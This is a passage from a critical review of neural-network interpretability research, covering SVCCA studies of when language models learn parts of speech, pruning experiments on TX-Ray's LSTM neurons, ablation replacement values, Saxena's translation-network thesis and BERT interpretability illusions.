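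The claim that language models learn parts of speech early may still be true, and Saphra and Lopez (2018) provide better evidence for it in *Language Models Learn POS First*. They followed a two-layer LSTM through its training on English Wikipedia and compared it with separate LSTMs trained to predict either parts of speech or, as a stand-in for topic, the Wikipedia article a text came from. Similarity to the part-of-speech network was high almost at once, rose a little further and then declined slightly, while similarity to the topic network kept rising throughout training.

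Their measure of similarity, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), does not require neurons in the two networks to correspond. Both networks read the same text, and the researcher records a layer of each. The first step discards the directions in which the activations vary least, keeping 99% of the variance. The second step looks for a weighted sum of one network's remaining activations and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible:

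$$\rho = \max_{w,v}\ \operatorname{corr}(Xw,\ Yv)$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of activations, with one row per token, and $w$ and $v$ are the weights of the two sums. It then repeats the search for further pairs of sums. Information that is spread across hundreds of neurons can therefore count towards the score, whereas TX-Ray would divide it among hundreds of lists or miss it.

A longer paper, *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018), adds the comparisons that TX-Ray lacks. To estimate the highest realistic similarity score, Saphra and Lopez compared the language model with a second one that had the same design and training text but different initial weights. The score was only about 0.64, so 0.5 against a tagger would be high. To measure how much similarity arises without any knowledge of the tags, they compared the language model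 with taggers trained on randomly shuffled labels. Their similarity scores were above zero, probably because the structure of the text shapes a network even when its labels are meaningless.

Among the properties Saphra and Lopez tested, coarse part-of-speech tags gave the strongest similarity between the recurrent layers and a network that predicts the property. Similarity to a network trained on real topics rose during training but stayed below the similarity to a network trained on random topics. They suggest that the language model first discards the context it would need to identify a topic and only later learns to retain more of it.

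They also tried ordinary probes on the same model. The probes' results barely changed during training, even though the model's predictions and internal states changed considerably. This may be partly because a probe can memorise each word's usual tag, since most words have only one. TX-Ray's part-of-speech plots have the same weakness, because a neuron's tags follow from its words.

The two studies use "early" for different amounts of training. Saphra and Lopez took their first measurement after one pass through 227 million tokens, whereas the TX-Ray network's entire pretraining, fifty passes through WikiText-2, covered only about 100 million. Saphra and Lopez's result makes it plausible that part-of-speech information appears before topic information, but it does not show that a network acquires part-of-speech information from the two million words in one epoch of WikiText-2.

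The shorter paper also shows how closely word frequency and part of speech are connected during training. Saphra and Lopez measured how concentrated the training signal for each word was, using the ratio

$$c(x) = \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|x\|_1}$$

The ratio is 1 if the whole signal goes to one neuron and about 0.026 if it is spread evenly over 1,500. Frequent words had more concentrated signals. Concentration rose early and then levelled off for word classes with few members, such as pronouns and prepositions, but kept rising for nouns and verbs. Frequent function words may therefore shape the network first, and a study of early learning has to separate the effect of their grammar from the effect of how often they occur.

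### Changes in activity without learning

TX-Ray treats a change in a neuron's distribution as a change in what the network knows. As a precedent for measuring learning this way, Rethmeier and colleagues cite a study of rats that also compares distributions by Hellinger distance, but that study gives reason to be cautious about the inference. In *Medial prefrontal cortex population activity is plastic irrespective of learning*, Singh, Peyrache and Humphries analysed recordings from an experiment that Peyrache and other researchers had published in 2009. The recordings covered between 12 and 55 neurons at a time in four rats that were learning which arm of a Y-shaped maze held a reward. Each session consisted of sleep, training on the maze and then more sleep.

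They divided the recordings into short time bins and noted which neurons fired in each. With three neurons, the pattern 101 would mean that the first and third fired and the second did not. They called each pattern a "word" and counted how often each one occurred. The resulting distributions describe the joint activity of a group of neurons, whereas TX-Ray's describe one neuron's response to ordinary words. The distances are also on different scales, because the formula in the rat study omits the final square root. Its value of 0.27 for one session would be 0.52 on TX-Ray's scale.

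Two limited samples from the same distribution will always differ a little. To allow for this, Singh and colleagues pooled the patterns from both periods of sleep, then drew new samples of the original sizes and measured the distance between them, 20 times per session. In all ten sessions in which a rat learned a rule, the real distance between sleep before and after training was larger than expected from this resampling. But it was also consistently larger, by a similar margin, in the 17 sessions in which the rat stuck to one strategy and showed no sign of learning. They conclude that a change in the statistics of neural activity is "not in itself evidence of learning". Humphries (2024), in *Plasticity of neural population activity in the medial prefrontal cortex*, repeats that the activity changes constantly, whether or not the animal learns.

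What did distinguish the learning sessions was the direction of the change. Singh and colleagues compared activity during training with each period of sleep, using the ratio

$$C = \frac{D(\text{before}) - D(\text{after})}{D(\text{before}) + D(\text{after})}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the distribution during training and the one during sleep before or after it. In one learning session the distances were 0.34 and 0.26, so $C$ is about 0.13, and activity during training was closer to the sleep that followed. With time bins of 20 milliseconds or less, the learning sessions consistently had positive values. The other sessions showed no consistent direction.

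Separate changes in how readily each neuron fired could account for almost all of the change between the two periods of sleep. The changes carried over from learning also involved neurons whose firing rates had begun to rise and fall together. A method that examines one neuron at a time could miss this coordination, because two neurons in an LSTM could become closely coordinated while each kept the same list of words.

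The comparison with rats is limited because a brain changes by itself, while the weights of an LSTM change only when someone trains it. Any difference between two epochs of pretraining on the same text is therefore a result of training. The difference may still be incidental, because training presents examples in a random order, and a slightly different order would leave slightly different weights and, under the argmax rule, different winners. The small distances between epochs 48 and 49 show that the measure stays low when the network barely changes, but they cannot show how much of a larger distance reflects something useful.

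The nearest equivalent in fine-tuning to a session without learning would be to fine-tune a second copy of the pretrained network on the same reviews with the "positive" and "negative" labels shuffled. Its weights would change and it could memorise some labels, but it could learn nothing general about sentiment. If it also ended up with about 675 shared and 740 empty neurons, those counts would reflect the process of fine-tuning rather than the knowledge gained from it. Repeating the ordinary fine-tuning with the reviews in a different order would also help separate changes the task requires, which should mostly recur, from accidental ones.

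## Pruning as a test of which neurons generalise (2020)

Neuron 200 gained a distribution during fine-tuning, and its list includes "great", "superb", "gorgeous" and "disappointing". It looks like a neuron for opinions about films, but an explanation that makes sense to a reader can still be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the network reaches its output. Rethmeier and colleagues therefore used pruning as a check. If the distributions identify neurons that matter for a task, removing those neurons should change the network's score. (Later researchers tested written descriptions of neurons with similar interventions.)

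### The four experiments

They pruned four groups of neurons, one group at a time, from the network they had fine-tuned on film reviews, and reported the relative change in its F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of reviews classified as positive that are positive, and recall, the share of positive reviews that the network finds. For example, a fall from 80 to 77 is a relative change of (77 − 80)/80, or −3.75%.

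| Neurons removed | Share of activation mass | Training F1 | Test F1 | What the neurons held, according to Rethmeier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 740 empty neurons | None | +3.65% | +2.80% | Noise |
| 20 least active | 0.004% | -3.79% | 0.00% | Overfitted knowledge |
| 20 most active | 83.12% | -4.99% | -1.43% | Generalising knowledge |
| 85 gained neurons | 3.006% | -3.71% | -3.87% | Knowledge from the new task only |

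Activation mass here is the sum of winning activations only, so the empty neurons have none. The two groups of 20 come from the neurons that still had a distribution after fine-tuning. The unpruned network scored about 80% on the test reviews, so the 2.80% gain from removing the empty neurons is about 2.2 percentage points.

A neuron that has memorised particular training reviews should help with those reviews and not with new ones, so removing it should lower the training score but not the score on new reviews. The 20 least active neurons fit this pattern. Removing the 85 gained neurons lowered both scores about equally. Rethmeier and colleagues suggest this is because the gained neurons have no backups, whereas other neurons may partly duplicate what a neuron learned in pretraining.

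### Problems with the interpretation

Removing the 740 "dead" neurons changed the classification score. Removing neurons that always output zero could not have done this, so at least some of the 740 were active and influenced the classification.

The effect of removing the 20 least active neurons is harder to explain. The 20 most active had about 20,000 times as much activation mass, but removing them lowered training F1 by only 1.3 times as much. Recorded mass is evidently a poor predictor of how much the training score depends on a neuron. One reason may be that the classifier uses only the network's state at the end of a review, whereas the mass sums winning activations over every token.

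Rethmeier and colleagues found that each of these 20 neurons had exactly one token in its list, and took this as a sign of over-specialisation. But neurons with so little mass could hardly have longer lists. If their winning activations were of ordinary size, 0.004% of the mass corresponds to about one token in 25,000. In a text of 400,000 tokens, that is 16 wins, or roughly one per neuron. Most reviews would contain none of these wins, so the neurons probably affected the training score through activations that were not the highest in the layer.

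The labels are also not entirely consistent. The paper's table labels the 20 most active neurons as generalising, while its text describes them as overfitted to the training data. The abstract describes the 85 gained neurons as apparently overfitted, although removing them hurt performance slightly more on new reviews than on training reviews. Rethmeier and colleagues also fine-tuned the network only moderately, to study it before it overfitted.

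The main weakness is that they report no comparison with pruning randomly chosen groups of the same size, and no repeated runs. On the training reviews, three of the four changes were between 3.6% and 3.8% in size, although the groups contained 20, 85 and 740 neurons. Perhaps removing almost any group shifts the score by about that much. The test loss could also be larger for the gained neurons because their group was more than four times as large as either group of 20. Saxena's pruning of translation networks gave contrary results.

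Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, include the missing control. They compare each set of components with a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types, and define the set's necessity as

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the chosen set}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

For TX-Ray, one could prune 740 randomly chosen neurons, repeat this a few hundred times with new random sets, and count how often F1 rises by 2.80% or more. If it rarely did, the gain would depend on pruning the empty neurons specifically. Fine-tuning several copies of the network would then show whether the effect recurs.

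### Lottery tickets

Rethmeier and colleagues compare the components they found to "lottery tickets", a term from Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller one that can learn the task equally well by itself. Frankle and Carbin's procedure for finding it is:

1. Give a network random weights and keep a copy of them.
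2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights that are closest to zero after training.
4. Reset each remaining weight to its value in the copy, and train again.

They usually did this in rounds, removing a fraction of the remaining weights each time. On handwritten digits, test accuracy rose by more than 0.3 percentage points when 13.5% of the weights remained. In three small networks that classify photographs, the best gains were between 3.3 and 3.5 points. An improvement of about 2 points after pruning is therefore not implausible in itself.

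But Frankle and Carbin remove individual weights and retrain, so their result concerns what the remaining network can learn, while TX-Ray removes whole neurons from a finished network and measures what is left. Frankle and Carbin's controls are also much stronger. They averaged five trials, and gave each smaller network new random weights three times while keeping its structure. The networks with new weights learned more slowly and lost accuracy after much less pruning, which showed that the original starting weights mattered. The TX-Ray experiments include no comparable test, so the neurons that remain after pruning are "tickets" only in a loose sense.

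### Whether selective neurons are important

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had already tested whether the most selective units in an image classifier are also the most important. They measured a unit's selectivity for one class of images as

$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its mean activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.6 on horses and 0.2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's error grew.

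A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it caused. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and -0.428 in one for small photographs, where more selective units tended to matter less, mostly in the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warn that methods based on a unit's preferred inputs, including activation maximisation, may therefore be misleading. They measured selectivity for classes, not simpler features, so the warning applies less directly to a neuron that responds to particular words.

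In another experiment, they trained some networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and then removed units in ten random orders. Training accuracy fell much faster in these networks than in networks trained on the correct labels. If the film-review network in TX-Ray had memorised some of its training data, removing 20 neurons at random might also have lowered its training score. In that case, the drop could be a sign that the network was overfitted, but it would not show that those 20 neurons were the overfitted part.

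Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that overall accuracy can hide what a selective unit does. In a network that recognises 365 kinds of places, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. A unit's selectivity predicted the damage to the worst-affected class well, but predicted overall damage poorly. In TX-Ray, the F1 score over all reviews could hide similar effects. For example, one of the gained neurons has only "walter" in its list, so one would look for its effect in reviews that mention a Walter.

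Removing one unit at a time can also miss a unit's importance if other units duplicate it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single units but found signs of a mild benefit from selectivity when they removed several together. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided the problem by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. Reducing selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2% in one image network, and in another they could cut it by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy. Increasing selectivity made every network perform worse.

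How much a network relies on selective neurons also depends on the stage of training and the layer. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that selective neurons appear in the first few epochs of an image network's training, when removing them does the most damage. Discouraging selectivity from the start impaired learning, but discouraging it from the fifth epoch onwards made little difference. Removing random neurons always did more damage than removing selective ones in the early and middle parts of the network, but did less in the last part, just before classification. TX-Ray's only hidden layer also feeds directly into the classifier, so its selective neurons may matter more than the results for early layers suggest.

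Research on language models has since shifted from studying what activates neurons to directly estimating how they affect the output. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that ranking neurons by activation failed to find the critical ones in three models with 70 billion parameters. Estimates of effect have done better. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in six models, removing the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on a language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%.

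Li and Subramani also found that such neurons are specific to a task. Removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy on that task by 29.4 points more, on average, than removing the neurons of other tasks. But they found little consistency between examples of the same task. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of only 3.9% of those that mattered in any single example.

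Estimates of a single neuron's importance can be mostly noise. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) ranked neurons in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters by how much removing them damaged its written reasoning. Rankings from two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.059 for single neurons, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. In 90% of the groups of 100, the effect of removing the whole group had the opposite sign to the sum of its neurons' separate effects. These results may not carry over to an LSTM with 1,500 neurons, since the reasoning model has about 250,000, but importance estimates for a group of 20 should not be assumed reliable.

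Pruning has also raised scores in work other than TX-Ray. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on neurons that respond to the agent of a sentence, the one who performs the action. Setting their weights to zero before fine-tuning lowered F1 for agents by 2.9% and 1.9% in two small models and raised it by 1.9% and 14.4% in two larger ones. The paper suggests that the larger models had developed redundant or interfering representations, which resembles the "noise" that Rethmeier and colleagues attribute to empty neurons.

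### Setting a neuron to zero or to its mean

Removing a neuron has the same effect as fixing its output at zero. This is a fair way to remove it if its output is normally zero when nothing in the input activates it. If its output is normally some other value, zero is an unusual input to the later parts of the network and will affect what they compute.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. One neuron has a weight of 2 and an activation of 0.8 on positive reviews and 0.7 on negative ones. It adds 1.6 to the total for positive reviews and 1.4 for negative ones, so only the gap of 0.2 helps to tell them apart. Fixing the neuron at its mean of 0.75 removes the gap and leaves the average total unchanged. Fixing it at zero removes the gap too, but also lowers every total by about 1.5, which could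 turn many positive classifications into negative ones. The neuron would look important mainly because the classifier was trained with that constant amount included in the total.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information "deletion" and the misleading effect of the replacement value "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

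$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x, a),\ M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output for an input $x$, $M(x,a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early transformer, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, using the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as using zero and 33.0% as much as using the mean. Spoofing therefore accounted for most of the apparent importance under zero and much of it under the mean.

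Fixing a neuron at its mean is usually better than fixing it at zero if the neuron has a steady non-zero value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that using the mean deletes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. But Morcos and colleagues found that, in networks for small photographs, fixing units at their means did significantly more damage than fixing them at zero. Their units could not go below zero, and a unit that is off for most images and strongly on for a few rarely takes its mean value.

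Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose replacing a removed neuron's activation with its most common value instead of zero or its mean. When half the attention neurons of the language model Mistral 7B were removed at random, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.05% to 51.30% with the most common value, 49.71% with the mean and 48.03% with zero. The differences were small because most of these neurons are centred near zero. No constant is a good replacement for a neuron with two peaks, such as a sentiment neuron that is close to 1 in positive reviews and -1 in negative ones, whose mean may be near zero, a value it seldom takes.

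The choice of zero could matter a great deal for the 740 empty neurons. A neuron that stays close to -1 will always be empty, and setting it to zero is a large change. Across hundreds of neurons, such changes could add up to a nearly constant shift in the classifier's total, which would have the same effect as moving the threshold between positive and negative. Rethmeier and colleagues stopped fine-tuning at about 80% F1, so the original threshold may not have been the best one, and a shift in the right direction would raise F1 on both training and test reviews. Repeating the experiment with each neuron fixed at its mean would largely remove this shift.

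## The translation study and the three kinds of neuron (2020)

Saxena also pruned empty neurons in translation networks, where scores fell sharply instead of rising. These experiments are in the same master's thesis as the seven-neuron example. The thesis is dated October 2020 and has been available online since December 2024. One of its aims was to test whether pruning reduces catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what a network learned on one task when it trains on another.

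### Three kinds of knowledge

Saxena lists three kinds of knowledge that an analysis of token-activation distributions can find in neurons:

- Task-relevant knowledge appears to overfit to one particular task.
- Task-irrelevant knowledge reduces overfitting.
- Noise-sensitive knowledge is easily disturbed by noise in the input.

These definitions are loose. A network needs relevant knowledge to do a task, so relevance alone can't be a sign of overfitting. Saxena also writes that noise-sensitive knowledge "helps with better generalization", which makes sense only if it means that finding and removing such knowledge would help.

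No experiment in the thesis measures noise sensitivity. That would require disturbing the input, for example by misspelling words, and recording which neurons' activations change the most. Saxena leaves this to future work, planning to add noise to the lists of numbers that represent input words and then prune the most and least affected neurons. Later research on transformers did look for neurons that respond to misspelled words. Rethmeier and colleagues also labelled the empty neurons of their film-review network "noise" because of a change in F1, not a test with noisy text.

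The other two kinds are hard to match to measurements. Saxena treats the most active neurons as holding specialised knowledge, but the TX-Ray paper's table of pruning results labels them as generalising.

### A network that learns one language after another

Saxena's network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads an English sentence and produces 512 activations for each word, and the decoder writes the translation one word at a time. Both use gated recurrent units (GRUs), which resemble LSTMs but have no separate memory. Before each new word, an attention layer calculates how much weight the decoder should give to each word of the English sentence. The encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so its activations at a word can depend on later words as well as earlier ones. Crediting these activations to the current word alone is therefore an even rougher simplification than in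 an LSTM that reads only forwards.

Saxena first trained the network to copy about 153,000 English sentences so that the encoder would learn to represent English. Saxena then trained it to translate into German, French and Spanish in turn, with 40,000 sentence pairs for each language. Each step started with the encoder from the previous step.

It is unclear how much the encoder could change along the way. Saxena writes of freezing its weights at each step, but also reports large changes in activation between languages. An encoder with fixed weights would give the same activations for the same English sentence whatever the target language, though different test sentences could account for some of the changes. Perhaps Saxena kept a fixed copy of each finished network and went on training another copy, which would also explain why the score for copying English stays at exactly 0.9837 when later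 networks start from a pruned encoder. This matters for pruning because a neuron whose weights Saxena set to zero could learn again only if the encoder was still training.

### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) compares a translation with one written by a person, called the reference. The version that Saxena used counts matching sequences of one to four words:

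$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\ e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the translation's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the translation and the reference. The first factor penalises translations that are too short. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a BLEU "point" is 0.01 on this scale.

One of the thesis's test sentences is "my children are hungry", with the reference translation "meine kinder haben hunger". The unpruned network produced "meine kinder bist hungrig", which has the wrong verb form. The full stop counts as a word, so three of the output's five words match the reference, as does one of its four word pairs, but no three-word sequence does. The correct German sentence "meine kinder sind hungrig" would get the same counts. Scored alone, either translation would get a BLEU score of zero, because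 one factor in the product is zero. This is one reason researchers calculate BLEU over a whole test set.

Small differences in BLEU are weak evidence even then. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) estimates that when two systems differ by two BLEU points, human judges prefer the higher-scoring one only 77.2% of the time. Researchers now also use large language models as judges. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that these did well at comparing whole systems, but older metrics based on reference translations did better on individual segments.

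### Pruning before each new language

Before training on each new language, Saxena ran test sentences through the network from the previous step, chose a group of neurons and set their weights to zero. Saxena used the argmax rule to identify the empty neurons, but ranked all 512 by the sum of their activations, including negative ones, to find the most and least active.

| Neurons pruned before each step | German | French | Spanish |
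|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2133 | 0.2055 | 0.2308 |
| Empty neurons | 0.0535 | 0.0638 | 0.0865 |
| 5 most active (1%) | 0.1915 | 0.1924 | 0.1808 |
| 25 most active (5%) | 0.1918 | 0.2146 | 0.1464 |
| 51 most active (10%) | 0.1096 | 0.0960 | 0.0452 |
| 5 least active (1%) | 0.1915 | 0.1838 | 0.1983 |
| 25 least active (5%) | 0.1935 | 0.1983 | 0.1641 |
| 51 least active (10%) | 0.1993 | 0.1732 | 0.1432 |

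Pruning the empty neurons lowered BLEU by 14 to 16 points, far more than uncertainty in the metric could explain. Saxena reads the results as a loss of transferred knowledge at every stage, but the loss did not accumulate from one stage to the next. Pruning removed 75% of the unpruned score for German, 69% for French and 63% for Spanish.

The thesis does not give the number of empty neurons, which makes their effect hard to compare with the other rows. Almost half of the film-review network's neurons were empty after fine-tuning. If the share was similar here, Saxena removed about 250 neurons, five times as many as in the 10% rows, and the greater damage might be due only to removing more neurons. The thesis does not compare the empty neurons with random groups of the same size.

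Activity did predict damage when Saxena pruned 51 neurons. Removing the 51 most active roughly halved the German score, and one sample translation consisted largely of exclamation marks and the German word for "fingerprints". Removing the 51 least active lowered the score by only 1.4 points. When Saxena pruned five neurons, the German score was 0.1915 whether they were the most or the least active. This exact match could be a coincidence or a copying error.

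It is also unclear what "least active" means. It could mean the neurons with the lowest sums, which can have strongly negative activations, or the neurons that barely respond, whose sums are near zero. Every sum in the seven-neuron example is positive, so it does not show which kind Saxena pruned.

In one case, pruning improved the network: removing the 25 most active neurons raised the French score from 0.2055 to 0.2146, although Saxena writes that none of the pruned networks did better than the baseline. A network that went straight from copying English to learning French scored 0.2256, so learning German first seems to have lowered the score by about 0.02, and pruning may have helped by undoing almost half of that loss. This fits Saxena's idea that the most active neurons held knowledge specific to German, which was of little use for a language from another family.

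But the gain is only 0.9 points, and removing 5 or 51 of the most active neurons lowered the French score. Saxena reports one score per network, without repeated runs. *To prune, or not to prune* (2017) found high variance in training translation networks, so it reported the spread of BLEU scores over ten networks with different starting weights. Until someone repeats Saxena's experiment with different starting weights, the French gain could easily be chance.

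### Why the empty neurons mattered

Saxena attributes the collapse to the number of possible outputs. The film-review network had two output classes, whereas a translation network selects each word from a whole vocabulary. Saxena concludes that pruning empty neurons does not work for problems with so many possible outputs.

A network with a large vocabulary can still be pruned. See, Luong and Manning (2016), in *Compression of Neural Machine Translation Models via Pruning*, removed the 80% of weights closest to zero from an English-German network and then retrained it. Its score rose slightly, from 20.48 to 20.91 points. *To prune, or not to prune* also found a slightly higher score in a translation LSTM with 80% of its weights removed. Both studies removed individual weights rather than whole neurons, and See and colleagues' network had over 200 million weights and was trained on 4.5 million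 sentence pairs. The results show that a translation network can do without most of its weights, but not that Saxena could have removed any particular neuron without loss.

A simpler explanation is that the empty neurons carried information the decoder needed. The decoder receives all 512 activations at each word, not just the highest. In the seven-neuron example, Saxena's first procedure would remove neuron 7 as dead, and the procedure for the most active neurons would remove it as specialised.

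In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) set groups of neurons to zero in a small English-Spanish translation LSTM with 500 neurons in the layer they examined. Removing the 50 highest-ranked neurons lowered the translation score by 15 to 20 points, and removing the 50 lowest-ranked still lowered it by 2 to 3. They trained several networks separately and, in one of their rankings, placed a neuron high if its activations correlated strongly with those of some neuron in another network, on the idea that separate networks would tend to learn the same important properties. They did not rank neurons by activity.

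Two neurons near the top of that ranking show what a list of tokens can miss. The identity of the current word explained 94% of the variation in neuron 260's activations, so an average for each word would describe that neuron very well. For neuron 464, the word's identity explained only 10% of the variation, while the word's position in the sentence explained 92%. Its token-activation distribution would probably look like noise, although the neuron seems to be among the network's most important.

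Saxena's point about vocabulary may still explain why pruning did more harm in translation. The film-review classifier makes only one judgement about each review, using only the network's final state. A decoder can use the activations at every word and needs enough detail to tell "hungry" from "thirsty". On this view, translation uses more of the network's neurons, and a neuron can be useful without ever having the highest activation.

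The thesis also differs from the earlier experiment in its method. Rethmeier and colleagues pruned a finished classifier once and measured its score without further training. Saxena removed neurons that were empty on one task, then trained the network on another. A neuron that is empty while the network copies English might have been useful for German. The two results can both be right, but together they show that an empty distribution is not a reliable sign that a network can do without a neuron.

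### "Positive" and "negative" knowledge

Saxena also used summed activations to measure how much a network knows. If $a_{t,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at position $t$ in the test text, the calculation is

$$M_n = \sum_t a_{t,n}, \qquad K^{+} = \sum_{n:\,M_n>0} M_n, \qquad K^{-} = \sum_{n:\,M_n<0} M_n$$

Saxena calls $K^{+}$ the network's positive knowledge, $K^{-}$ its negative knowledge, and their total, which is the sum of every activation in the layer, its overall knowledge. In the chapter on pruning, Saxena states that more negative activations make translations worse. Saxena denies in a later footnote any claim that negative knowledge lowers performance, but writes in the conclusion that performance falls whenever negative knowledge grows more than positive knowledge.

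The sign of an activation cannot have this meaning, because the next layer can multiply a negative activation by a negative weight. In a GRU, one can reverse the signs of the weights that produce a neuron's new content and of all the weights that later multiply its activation. This flips the sign of every activation of that neuron but leaves the translations unchanged. Doing this for every neuron with a negative sum would remove all of a network's "negative knowledge" without changing its output.

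Negative values can be useful in real neurons. Bau and colleagues found a neuron in an English-Arabic network that tended to be positive at present-tense verbs and negative at past-tense ones. Its closest counterparts in the English-Spanish networks correlated with it at up to 0.56, while those in the English-French networks had correlations as strong as -0.69. The French networks had apparently learned the same distinction with the signs reversed. In an English-Spanish network, changing one neuron's activation turned the past tense into the present in 67% of cases.

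Saxena's own figures do not support the link between overall knowledge and performance either. The thesis compares four ways of training:

| Training | French BLEU | French overall knowledge (millions) | Spanish BLEU | Spanish overall knowledge (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on the language | 0.2318 | 0.05 | 0.2263 | -0.50 |
| Copying English, then the language | 0.2256 | 2.20 | 0.2181 | 1.97 |
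| Copying English, then all three languages together | 0.0903 | -0.28 | 0.0457 | -0.34 |
| Copying English, then each language in turn | 0.2055 | -1.42 | 0.2308 | 1.98 |

For French, the network that learned all three languages together has more overall knowledge than the one that learned them in turn, but less than half its BLEU score. For Spanish, the network that learned all three together also has more overall knowledge than the network trained directly, but the directly trained network's BLEU score is almost five times as high. The German figures follow Saxena's pattern, but they cover only three networks.

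The lack of a marker for the target language may be a simpler explanation for the poor results of learning three languages together. The thesis mentions that such networks usually receive a marker, but it does not describe adding one. Without it, the network would be trained on the same English sentence paired with German, French and Spanish translations, with nothing to indicate which language to produce.

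### "German knowledge" made of English words

Saxena also used signed sums to follow single neurons from one language to the next. Hellinger distance does not work with negative values, so Saxena measured change by subtracting each neuron's sum before a training step from its sum afterwards. Saxena then plotted the five words with the highest average activation for the neurons that had supposedly changed the most and the least.

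The thesis describes neuron 322 as replacing its English knowledge ("tag", "bid", "hand", "books", "well") with German knowledge ("racing", "profit", "raccoon", "trace", "nessie"). All ten words are English, because the encoder reads only English. The second list shows which English words activate the neuron in a network that translates into German. It may reflect something that German requires, but it is unclear from the words alone what that is.

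Five words are also a tiny sample of what these neurons respond to. According to the thesis, more than 4,000 different words activate neuron 135. Saxena suggests that it collects crime-related words after the French step, based on a list of five that includes "kills" and "outrage". Averages also favour rare words, so a theme among the first five could be accidental.

The labels for the most and least changed neurons do not match the numbers. In the German step, the sum for neuron 322, labelled the most changed, went from 1,129 to -3, while the sum for neuron 65, labelled the least changed, went from -3,465 to 3,854, a change more than six times as large. The "least changed" neuron also changed more than the "most changed" one in the French and Spanish steps. Ranking neurons by the signed difference instead of its size does not make all three pairs consistent.

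Some of the data seem to be misplaced. The same five words are listed as neuron 322's German knowledge and neuron 65's English knowledge. For neuron 135 after the French step, one table gives a sum of 0.05 over 4,317 different words, and another gives 272.6 over 4,540. The lower values are almost identical to those listed for the same neuron after the Spanish step, so Saxena may have copied the Spanish row into the French table. In that case, the neuron's sum fell from 588 to 273 when the network learned French, not to almost zero.

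## How the corpus and the activation range change a neuron's apparent meaning (2021 to 2025)

Saxena used a neuron's top five words on one set of test sentences to judge what it had learned. Other sentences might have given five quite different words. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the same neuron could seem to have one clear meaning on one collection of text and a different one on another.

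### One neuron with three apparent meanings

BERT places a special marker at the start of every input, and researchers often use the 768 activations at that marker to summarise the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues recorded these activations in BERT's final layer, without fine-tuning the model. Their sentences came from four sources: questions from the website Quora (164,246), Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset (58,645), a random sample of Wikipedia (203,736) and online novels (198,085). Within a source, they looked at the ten sentences that most activated each neuron they studied.

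Neuron 221 was the main example. On Quora, the sentences that activated it most were questions about what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears meant. In the question-answering passages, they described events and began with a date, such as the day in 1940 when an RAF pilot rammed a German bomber. In the novels, they described somebody taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each list suggests a different meaning for the neuron, and anyone who had seen only one list could have settled on its meaning with some confidence.

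To find out how common this was, two people noted any property that the sentences in each set of ten shared, such as a subject, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences had high activations or were a random sample.

| How the ten sentences were selected | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
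| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest value along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

A random direction is a randomly weighted sum of all 768 activations. These directions produced patterns as often as the neurons did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. This average probably comes from few neurons. The table has 25 sets across all four sources, and each neuron needs one set per source, so the table could cover at most six neurons in full.

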